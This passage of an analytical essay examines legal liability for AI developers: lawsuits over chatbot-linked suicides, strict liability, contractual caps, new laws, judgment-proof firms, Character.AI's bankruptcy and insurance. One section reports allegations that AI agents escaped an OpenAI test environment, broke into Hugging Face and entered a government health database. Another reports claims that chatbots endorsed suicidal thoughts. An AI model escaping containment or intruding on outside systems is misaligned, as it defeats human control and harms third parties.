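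Now suppose the developer could have spent $5 million training the model to ask one more question, about leg swelling or recent surgery, and that this would have caught 30 of the 50 with hardly any needless visits. A court should call the existing design defective, because that $5 million would have prevented $60 million of harm. A risk-utility test applied this carefully would reward a developer for telling dangerous cases from safe ones, whereas the defensive doctors of the 1980s and 1990s mostly did more of everything. But an injured person would have to find out that the extra question was possible, mostly from evidence the developer holds, and then show that it would have caught the clot in their case.

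The Raines have a promising argument that OpenAI could have used a safer design. They allege that OpenAI already had technology to block users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If this is true, the family can point to something close to a safer design that the company was already using elsewhere. OpenAI could reply that recognising a request for song lyrics is easier than recognising a person in danger.

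In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines also claim failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. A claimant must show that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger, and the court found this enough for the claim to proceed. The pastor would find this harder to show, since most adults have heard that chatbots make mistakes. A general warning applies equally to a model's good and bad answers, so it doesn't help anyone decide which to follow. To give a more useful warning, the model would have to detect when its own judgment was doubtful, and a model that could do that reliably would already make fewer bad judgments.

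### Settlements, and what changed after the lawsuits

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*), so no jury decided whether Character.AI's design was defective. Google was a defendant because Garcia alleged that it had supplied technology and computing power for the app. The agreement also covered Character.AI's founders and four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News, which said the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October.

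The settlement left the 2025 ruling as one trial court's preliminary view, which other courts may follow or ignore. Other developers can learn that somebody paid or agreed to do something, but not how much, so they still don't know what a bad judgment call could cost them.

*Raine* continues as one of the cases against OpenAI that a California court decided to coordinate, according to the court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The group included twelve cases in February, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the coordinated cases, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits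 Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on the same day, and Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, but also of falsely describing its product as "trustworthy and reliable". A state that can prove false advertising doesn't have to prove that a particular answer caused a particular injury. This could make such cases easier to win than a family's, though they penalise the company's claims about the model's judgment more directly than the judgment itself.

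Lawyers for the families are also encouraged by recent cases against social media companies. According to Futurism's *Bells Tolling*, some see the outcome of a case against Meta and YouTube as a sign of how chatbot cases may go. The comparison is imperfect because social media companies mostly host what other people write, while a chatbot company's own system produces the words.

Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters after families sued but before it settled, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*. On the day the Raines filed their suit, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services.

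The timing suggests that the suits mattered but doesn't prove they caused the changes. OpenAI can't have designed its planned safeguards in the hours after the Raines filed, although the prospect of a lawsuit may have affected when it announced them. Character.AI acted about a year after Garcia sued, when journalists and regulators were also pressing the company about teenagers. Separating these influences would require comparing the two companies with similar ones that faced the same publicity but no lawsuits, and there are too few chatbot companies for a convincing comparison.

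Character.AI's change is also a clear example of the defensive behaviour that liability encourages in doctors. Excluding everyone under 18 from open-ended chats probably prevents some terrible conversations and may well be the right policy, but it doesn't make the model any better at noticing that a 19-year-old is in danger. OpenAI's plan to refine its blocking would come closer to improving judgment, if it worked.

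### Hugging Face and other strangers

Unlike the pastor and the teenagers, who chose to use a chatbot, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed in November, alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment inside OpenAI, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's platform, and that OpenAI discovered this only days later.

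A negligence claim by Hugging Face would be more straightforward than the pastor's. Hugging Face would have to show that people at OpenAI failed to contain the test properly, which is the kind of question courts have plenty of experience with, and would not have to show that the agents used their discretion badly. The kind of harm could still be a problem, because negligence law gives less protection against purely financial losses than against injury or property damage. Product liability would fit poorly, since OpenAI was testing the agents and had not supplied them to Hugging Face or to a customer who used them against Hugging Face.

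The advocacy groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's unfair competition law. They want a court order to stop conduct that they say endangers the public, rather than compensation. The attorneys general also cite the break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in any of these cases, so it could receive nothing even if OpenAI lost them all. But an order that delayed OpenAI's next model by a few months would probably cost the company far more than the repairs at Hugging Face.

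The groups' complaint mentions other third parties, including the Australian government, whose healthcare database agents entered without permission, and the Philadelphia police, who received a false report. These incidents are alarming, but a false report may take the police only a few hours to handle, and compensatory damages for that would matter little to a large developer. Weil would add punitive damages when a small harm came close to being a much larger one.

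Some lawsuits seek to hold a developer liable for harm that a user did to someone else. A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and then himself. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed that suit to proceed alongside cases in state court, finding that the state cases would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible.

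Courts may reject claims for more indirect losses. In November a California appeals court declined to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Courts might also reject a school's claim against a chatbot's developer for the cost of counsellors it had to hire because pupils followed the chatbot's bad advice.

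### Should the developer pay however careful it was?

Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI development by treating it as an *abnormally dangerous activity*, the legal category that covers using dynamite and keeping tigers. Such activities are both risky and uncommon, and the liability covers only foreseeable harm that results from their inherent danger. A claimant would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

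The rule would fit Hugging Face's claim very well. Capable agents that escape from a test are close to the kind of danger Weil has in mind, and Hugging Face could not have avoided the harm by reading the terms of service more carefully. The rule fits the pastor's claim less well. Millions of people use chatbots for ordinary advice, and a court might decide that a wrong answer about a symptom is a familiar kind of mistake that has little to do with whatever makes frontier AI abnormally dangerous.

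Strict liability also differs from negligence in how it treats a model that does more good than harm. Suppose a free chatbot prevents 200 serious injuries a year by sending people to hospital in time, and causes ten by telling people to wait. A careful developer might pay for none of the ten under negligence, but it would pay for all ten under strict liability, and the 200 people it helped would owe it nothing. Strict liability therefore gives the developer a good reason to reduce the ten injuries to five, but the developer could also avoid the payments by closing the service.

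Weil argues that the costs should influence this decision. If an AI system's benefits exceed its risks, he says, developers and their customers should be willing to go ahead and cover the liability through higher prices. That works when users know what the benefit is worth to them and can pay for it, but less well for free medical advice, where the people who gain most may be those who could not afford a doctor.

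Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that the higher prices could leave victims worse off. He accepts that negligence or a defect may be very hard to prove because AI decisions are opaque, which is the usual argument for strict liability. But many victims already have health insurance that covers their injuries. A developer's liability insurance covers some of the same injuries again, and users pay for this second policy through the price of the product.

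Suppose strict liability reduced a user's expected injury costs from $10 to $8 a year but added $3 to the price for duplicate insurance. The user would be $1 worse off, even though the product had become safer. Geistfeld does not show that the real figures look like this, and the argument depends on how often health insurers can recover their payments from the damages. The argument is also much weaker for victims who didn't buy the product. Strict liability mostly benefits a victim like Hugging Face, which pays nothing extra for a test it isn't buying.

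Ball worries more about innovation. He observes that software companies have mostly avoided tort liability, and that rocket launches, Covid vaccines and mobile phone masts all benefited from legal waivers. He argues that software has been the main driver of American growth for at least two decades and that liability could bring that growth to a dramatic halt. His list is suggestive, but it includes only successes and leaves out technologies that developed under ordinary liability. We also can't tell from it how the technologies he lists would have done without waivers.

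In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared American manufacturing firms' expected liability costs with their research spending and new products. Higher liability costs went with more innovation at low and moderate levels, perhaps because firms redesigned their products to make them safer, but with less innovation at very high levels. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised research intensity by about 15%.

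These results fit both Weil's hopes and Ball's fears, at different levels of liability. They come from manufacturers of physical goods more than 30 years ago, and nobody knows what level of liability would make an AI company begin to cut back. But the leading developers are probably closer to the low end, since the best-known case settled on undisclosed terms and many of the others are still in their early stages. If so, somewhat more liability might well produce more research into safer models, while full strict liability for every piece of bad advice could be too much.

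Ball is not sure that AI should stay protected. He considers a compromise called a safe harbour, under which developers that met agreed best practices would escape liability. This would give developers a clear target and reduce frivolous suits. Weil objects that the best available practice may not be good enough. A safe harbour would also work particularly badly for models that use discretion, because a developer could meet every item on a checklist and still release a model with poor judgment in cases the checklist did not anticipate.

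### How contracts move the loss

A developer can also use its contracts to reduce what it stands to lose. Ball explains that software companies usually offer their products "as is" and disclaim liability in long terms that customers cannot negotiate. Makers of physical goods did the same until courts rejected such disclaimers in the twentieth century. If courts treat ChatGPT as a product like a ladder or a car, OpenAI's terms may therefore protect it much less against an injured user, and the test of defectiveness may also change. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that the company has already cited both misuse and limited liability in its defence against the Raines.

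OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms from 2025 cap their liability to business customers at twelve months' fees. Suppose a clinic pays $60,000 a year for a model that advises patients. The model tells a patient to wait, and a court holds the clinic and the developer equally responsible for $3 million of harm. The patient never agreed to the cap and in many states can collect the whole sum from the clinic. The clinic would normally seek the developer's half, $1.5 million, but if the cap applies to that claim, the clinic recovers only $60,000 and bears the remaining $2.94 million.

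The patient in this example receives full compensation, but the contract changes who has a reason to improve the model. The clinic can supervise the model more closely or stop using it, but only the developer can retrain it, and the developer has just $60,000 at stake. A hospital group that spends $20 million a year would have a higher cap under the same terms and could negotiate better ones, so developers probably have more reason to worry about a model's judgment when their largest customers rely on it.

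If a publisher sued the clinic over a medical textbook the model had copied, however, the developer would probably pay, because companies such as OpenAI have matched Microsoft's promise to cover copyright claims. These promises, called *indemnities*, often fall outside the cap. A developer can therefore have a larger stake in whether its model copies a paragraph than in whether it sends a sick person home. The Raines' allegation about OpenAI's blocking technology fits this pattern, although copying is also easier to detect than poor judgment.

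Ball would build on contracts rather than restrict them. He imagines AI systems negotiating terms for each commercial use of an agent, so that a developer might accept much more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. In return, the developer would get protection from tort claims. Such a contract could set a price for the model's discretion in advance, which a lawsuit cannot do, and a customer could learn something from that price about how much the developer trusts the model in that job.

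A reader commenting on the essay raised the problem of strangers, who have no contract with the developer. Ball suggests that the parties could include compensation for third parties in their terms. But the florist and the developer would both save money by keeping that compensation low, and the person their agent might harm would have no say in the terms. Legislators would probably have to set a minimum, as Ball accepts for users, and his shield would have to let strangers sue whenever the contract gave them too little.

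### New laws in California, Washington and Europe

California has moved away from liability in its main AI safety law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some serious harms. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to report on their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

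The cap limits the state's penalty under SB 53, but victims can still sue for their losses in tort. Schwarcz and Wolff defend the law's emphasis on transparency because they doubt that stricter liability would make many kinds of AI safer. They also think incident reports would help everyone measure the risks. The reports could help claimants too, because a developer that has already told the state about a series of similar incidents will find it harder to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

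The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That could help a victim like Hugging Face, which would not have to fit an agent's decision into legal categories designed for careless people or faulty goods. It would do less for the pastor, who was a user rather than a third party. A developer might also argue that it intended the model to use its judgment, so even a bad decision was not "unintended". Congress has not passed the draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

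The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive gives injured consumers stronger protection. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant doesn't have to prove negligence, and courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can try to rebut that presumption, but it cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit this liability.

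A European in the pastor's position would therefore have an easier time than the pastor will in California, though he would still have to persuade a court that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. In most countries, the company could also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it released the product. That defence could be important for AI, because even the developer may not know why a model made a decision.

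The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses. Only individuals can claim under it, not companies. Hugging Face therefore could not use it, and neither could a business that lost money because an agent approved the wrong payment. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in a wider range of cases. In 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so victims outside the existing directive still depend on each member state's ordinary negligence law.

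## Developers who cannot pay for the harm they cause

Economists call a company *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. If a court orders a company that has only $20 billion to pay $100 billion, the victims go without the rest. Such a company also has less reason to be careful, because harm beyond the point of bankruptcy costs it nothing extra.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this incentive in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let p be the probability of an accident, H the harm it would do, and A the firm's assets. Under strict liability, a firm with enough assets to cover H expects to pay p × H. A firm with assets worth less than H can lose only what it has, so it expects to pay p × A.

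Suppose an AI developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $300 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution would save society $500 million on average (0.5% of $100 billion), which is more than it costs. But it would save the developer only $100 million (0.5% of $20 billion), so the developer skips it. The precaution would be worth its cost to the developer only if the developer had at least $60 billion to lose.

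The developer has even less reason to make an accident smaller. Halving the harm to $50 billion, perhaps by limiting how many outside systems an agent can reach, would again save society $500 million on average. The developer would save nothing, because it would lose its entire $20 billion in either accident.

A negligence rule makes the problem less severe, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes no damages. Suppose the precaution that halves the chance of an accident cost only $150 million, and courts treated it as part of reasonable care. The developer would skip it under strict liability, where it would still save only $100 million, but would buy it under negligence, where it would remove the entire expected payment of $200 million. This is awkward for Weil's proposal of strict liability for frontier AI, although the result depends on courts knowing which precautions to require.

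*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a complication that the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990. When a firm goes bankrupt, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to its victims. The victims in effect pay for part of those precautions, which can make a poor firm more careful, or even too careful.

A hypothetical small firm has $20 million and a 60% chance of causing $22 million of harm. It can spend $3 million to cut that chance to 50%. If it does nothing, it has a 40% chance of keeping $20 million, which is worth $8 million on average. If it buys the precaution, it has a 50% chance of keeping $17 million, which is worth $8.5 million on average. So it buys the precaution, even though the $3 million prevents only $2.2 million of harm on average.

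This subsidy almost disappears when disasters are rare. If the AI developer spent $300 million on its precaution, it would bear the whole cost in the 99.5% of cases without an accident. Victims would bear it in the other 0.5%, so the subsidy would be worth $1.5 million on average. Trout notes that Beard's effect also applies only to spending that makes an accident less likely, not to spending that makes it less harmful.

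### Two ways to make firms pay

A government can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. If every frontier developer needed $60 billion, the developer in the example would have enough to lose that the precaution would be worthwhile. But Shavell, comparing the two standard remedies in 2005, warned that an asset requirement keeps out firms that cannot meet it, including some whose work would do more good than harm. In AI, the requirement would also protect the largest companies from competition. And a company can lose its money after a regulator checks its accounts but before an accident happens, unless someone else holds the money.

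The other remedy is compulsory insurance. A firm then needs only enough money for the premium, so smaller firms can stay in business. Insurance gives firms a reason to take care if the insurer can tell how careful each one is and charge careless firms more. Otherwise a firm pays the same premium however careful it is, and an asset requirement may work better because the firm risks its own money.

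The choice also depends on what the firm can control. Trout reports that asset requirements may be better when a firm mostly controls the probability of an accident, and insurance when it mostly controls the size. The AI example shows why. With $60 billion in assets, the developer would save only $100 million on average by halving a $100 billion accident, because its loss would fall from $60 billion to $50 billion. An insurer that covered the full $100 billion would save $500 million and could insist on the change. (Whether anyone would sell so much cover is a separate problem.)

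The firms that most need this insurance are unlikely to buy it voluntarily. To break even, an insurer would have to charge at least $1 billion a year for full cover against a 1% chance of $100 billion of harm. Without insurance, the developer expects to lose only $200 million. It would be paying mostly to protect other people, so a government would have to require the insurance.

### Small firms in dangerous industries

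If bankruptcy protects firms from liability, dangerous work should move towards firms with little to lose. Diseases such as cancer can take decades to appear, and by then a small company may no longer exist. Ringleb and Wiggins tested this prediction in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), one of two environmental studies that Trout cites as strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. They compared the growth in small companies between 1967 and 1980 across American industries with different levels of worker exposure to hazardous substances. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the US by about 20%.

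The effect is large, but the comparison isn't conclusive. Hazardous industries differ from safer ones in other ways, and a large firm might hire a small specialist because the specialist is better at the work. The number of firms also doesn't show whether those firms became less careful.

Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) comes closer to showing this. Oil and gas wells can contaminate groundwater, and a producer that goes bankrupt may leave its wells for the state to clean up. In the early 2000s Texas began to require producers to post bonds. A producer could usually buy one from a surety company, which promised to pay the state if the producer did not meet its obligations. The bonds were modest, from $25,000 for a producer with up to ten wells to $250,000 for one with a hundred or more.

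Boomhower used state records to track producers before and after the rule. About 6% left the market almost immediately, mostly small firms with worse environmental records than the rest. The smaller producers that stayed cut their output by a few per cent, while the largest, which pump most of the oil, changed little. Environmental problems, including groundwater contamination, fell sharply.

The large producers make this study more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison. They could already pay for their damage, so a bond should hardly have changed their incentives. If a change in the oil price or drilling technology had caused the improvement, the large firms would probably have improved more than they did.

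Much of the benefit in Texas seems to have come from getting rid of the worst producers. A $25,000 bond is small next to the damage a bad well can do, but a producer that couldn't persuade a surety to back it had to find the money itself or close. Sureties would find AI developers harder to judge. Texas had thousands of producers doing similar work, and people in the business knew roughly what it cost to plug a well. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and nobody has much experience of what their worst accidents cost.

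The studies may apply better to deployers than to developers. A tiny company can't train a frontier model, which costs billions of dollars, but it can easily use one for something dangerous. Suppose a developer stops offering medical advice for fear of lawsuits and licenses its model to 30 start-ups that do offer it, with $2 million each. Patients would receive much the same advice from companies that could pay very little if it harmed them. A patient could still sue the developer, but would first have to show that it was legally responsible for what the start-up did with its model.

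### Could the leading developers pay $20 billion?

Trout tested whether AI companies were judgment-proof by asking which could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion. He chose that sum because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to be in the low billions, and some companies hold several. His figures come from mid-2025.

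| Company | Finances in mid-2025 | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets in the hundreds of billions each | Almost certainly |
| xAI | Valuation of $80 billion, a supercomputer, and Elon Musk's backing | Probably |
| OpenAI | Valuation of $300 billion, estimated 2024 loss of $5 billion | Only if investors put in more money |
| Anthropic | Valuation of about $60 billion, revenue of about $2 billion a year | Possibly, by raising more money |
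| Scale AI, Cohere, Mistral, Imbue | Revenue from under $10 million to about $900 million a year | Probably not |

It is hard to judge whether OpenAI could pay for the harm it caused. Its investors might put in another $20 billion to protect what they already own, or they might rush to sell their shares, in which case the company could soon be bankrupt. Trout expects the start-ups to be either very judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court awards, or not judgment-proof at all. Most of their value lies in algorithms, brands and staff. Staff can leave, even for a competitor, because California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements.

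The verdict on xAI seems too generous. Musk was worth about $374 billion, but limited liability would normally keep that money out of victims' reach. He might choose to rescue xAI, but a victim could not count on it. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, a much larger business, but xAI's victims can reach the rest of SpaceX's assets only if SpaceX itself is legally responsible or decides to pay.

The largest companies have also taken on such large commitments since 2025 that they have less money to spare than their size suggests. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), and the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. These companies could almost certainly still find $20 billion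 by borrowing, selling assets or building fewer data centres. But if demand for AI collapsed after a disaster, they would still have to pay for much of what they had ordered.

Anthropic's financial position looks stronger than it did. In October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public, and a listed company can often raise money quickly by selling new ones. But a $20 billion liability would probably follow an alarming failure of a model, which would also make investors doubt the company's future sales just when it needed their money.

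Trout concludes, to his surprise, that judgment-proofness is not the main reason to worry about how careful these companies are. He had earlier argued that it was. He suspects that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Shavell's formula counts only what a firm owns today, but the owners of a company that goes bankrupt also lose all its future profits.

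This makes a large difference for a company like OpenAI in 2025. Suppose it was worth $300 billion to its owners and faced the earlier 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. If that harm occurred, the owners would lose at least $100 billion, either by paying the damages or by losing the company. Halving the risk would therefore save them at least $500 million on average, so they should be willing to spend $300 million on the precaution, even if the company had so little cash that victims would receive almost no compensation.

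The same valuation also makes delay expensive. If the precaution delayed a new model long enough to cut the company's value by 1%, it would cost the owners $3 billion, and they would skip it. Trout thinks many start-ups neglect rare disasters because their most obvious threat is falling behind competitors. This seems to me to describe the incentives correctly, and a rule requiring more cash in the bank would do little to change them.

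His test also doesn't show whether a company could pay larger claims. A company that can pay $20 billion may still be judgment-proof against a $100 billion claim, and some harms would exceed what any firm could pay.

### What Character.AI had left

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

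It then held an auction, and the winning bid for the app, brand and AI models was over $32 million, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of that was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. The two bids total a little over $52 million, about a twentieth of the 2023 valuation. The court still has to approve both sales, at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

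Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as the law allows, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, a family would generally be unable to sue the new owner over something the chatbot said before the sale. Families with claims would probably have to seek payment from the proceeds of the sale instead. The terms also help them in one way, because a buyer will pay more for a business without old lawsuits, which leaves more money to share.

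But when a developer goes bankrupt, the people it injured are usually paid after several other groups. Lenders with collateral are paid first, up to the value of the collateral, followed by the lawyers and bankers who run the bankruptcy, and then certain taxes and wages. Injured people normally share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. A teenager who opens an app can't demand collateral first, as a bank can before it lends.

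Suppose the sales bring in $52 million, and creditors with priority take $22 million. If suppliers have claims of $50 million and injured families have claims of $100 million, the remaining $30 million would pay both groups 20 cents on the dollar. A family with a $5 million claim would receive $1 million. The real shares could be much larger or smaller. The early court filings reviewed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) did not address how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits.

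The families who settled in January may be in a better position. If Character.AI had paid them in full by the summer, they can probably keep the money. If it still owed them instalments, they are likely to be ordinary creditors for the rest. Character.AI's bankruptcy does not affect any share that Google agreed to pay.

Other families' cases against Character.AI were still open in June (Levine, 2026, *Character.AI & Google Move to Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*). Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company. A judge paused one such case in May after Lovo, an AI voiceover company, filed for bankruptcy. A group of voice actors had accused it of training on their voices without permission (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy*). Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, too little to compensate many actors or even pay for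 a long trial. Families suing Character.AI have a better prospect of compensation if they can show that Google was also responsible, because a bankruptcy pause doesn't normally protect other defendants.

Liability insurance could also help the families, since a policy may pay injured people money that other creditors can't claim. It is not publicly clear how much cover Character.AI had or whether its insurers accept that it applies. A policy could easily be the largest source of money available to the families, or an exclusion could make it worthless.

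Compensating these families also conflicts with protecting other children. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general objected to the sale because users' private conversations would go with the app. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, they said the sale involved more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The company now says the buyer will not get the accounts or data of users under 18. That is better for the children, but anything that lowers the value of the business also leaves less money for the people it has harmed.

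### Did the lawsuits sink it?

Colin Adams, Character.ai's chief executive, blamed its bankruptcy filing on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In a sworn statement, he cited high legal costs, the struggle to become profitable, and potential investors' concern about litigation, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*. He also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

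Lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.ai's bankruptcy. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. Between January and August 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. Even if it had matched that revenue every month and had no legal costs, it would have lost more than $4 million a month.

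In August it was actually losing $8–9 million a month. Legal costs must have made up some of the difference, but lower revenue and other expenses would have contributed too, and the published figures don't separate them.

The lawsuits may have done more damage by frightening investors. Koebler argues that many AI companies have costs like Character.AI's, but that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new cash, and Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising. Potential investors in Character.AI had to consider that their money might go to the people suing it. If that deterred them, the lawsuits could have ended the company's last chance of survival, although investors had plenty of other reasons to refuse, given its accounts.

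This bankruptcy gives other developers only weak evidence that harming users will destroy a company. It is better evidence that victims can't rely on a developer to still have money when they need it. Even Megan Garcia's case, which never reached trial, took 15 months to settle. At August's rate of loss, Character.AI would have lost at least $120 million in that time, more than all the assets it reported.

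Running out of money should also have weakened Character.AI's motive to be careful. A company that expects to close within a year has little financial reason to prevent a lawsuit that will arrive in three. Yet Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats and directed users to mental health resources while it was losing money every month. Presumably it cared about more than future damages. It had to reassure regulators and possible buyers, and CNN reported that it had brought in Karandeep Anand as chief executive in 2025 partly to improve its reputation on safety. Its leaders may also have wanted to protect children from harm.

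### Who inside the company loses

When Character.AI went bankrupt, several of the people who had made its most important decisions already worked elsewhere. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, had returned to Google, and Anand had joined Disney the month before. The founders still faced some risk, because families had sued them personally as well as the company, but they could have good careers even if Character.AI didn't survive.

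When a company stands to lose $20 billion, each of its shareholders and employees has less at stake. Shareholders lose the value of their shares, and a large investment fund may own small parts of a hundred start-ups and expect many of them to fail. Engineers may lose their jobs and some stock, but skilled AI engineers can usually find other work. By contrast, a surgeon who operates carelessly can lose personal savings and a licence as well as a job.

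Giving executives more shares increases what they have at stake, but it can also encourage them to gamble. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could release a model early, with a 90% chance of adding $30 billion to its value and a 10% chance of causing $400 billion of harm and destroying the company. Shareholders gain $17 billion on average, because they receive all of the gain and lose at most $100 billion. Society loses $13 billion on average, even if the $30 billion is counted as a benefit to society. An executive who owned a lot of shares would have a good financial reason to release the model.

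Anthropic's plans for its public listing separate control from financial stake unusually clearly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). A holding company belonging to the seven co-founders has one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

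If a disaster destroyed Anthropic today, a founder with $10 billion of shares would lose the full $10 billion. After giving 80% of the shares to charity, the founder would lose only $2 billion, despite having had the same influence over the decisions that led to the disaster. If the charities had already sold their shares, other investors would bear the remaining $8 billion loss.

This is less worrying than it may sound, because two billion dollars is still a huge loss for one person, and someone who plans to give money away may care a great deal whether it reaches the cause. The gambling example also supports the structure, since trustees without shares gain nothing directly from releasing a model early and may be better placed to refuse than someone who would make a fortune from it.

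If Anthropic loses a lot of money, the people in control won't bear most of the loss. This matters to a user who trusts the company's models because it has so much to lose. The trustees in particular have almost no financial reason to be either careful or reckless. If they are careful, it will be because of what they believe and what they think their job requires, so a user who relies on them is mostly trusting their judgment rather than their financial stake.

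## Insurance and moral hazard

When a developer buys liability insurance, both its own money and the insurer's are available to compensate people harmed by its model. Victims are then more likely to be paid in full, but the developer has less to lose if the model decides badly. Abraham, in *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*, describes the tort system as ambivalent about insurance for this reason. The resulting moral hazard could undo much of the benefit of making developers liable.

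How much insurance weakens the incentive to take care that liability creates depends on what the developer could have paid without insurance, and on whether the premium falls when the developer takes more care. Suppose a firm with $200 million in assets runs a model that has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm. A $5 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%, preventing $10 million of harm on average, so it is worth its cost to society. The table shows what the precaution would save the firm, assuming strict liability and an insurer that charges just enough to break even.

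| The firm's insurance | Yearly cost of the risk without the precaution | Yearly cost of the risk with it | Saving | Does the firm spend the $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | No |
| Full cover, premium tracks care | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | $20 million | $20 million | Nothing | No |

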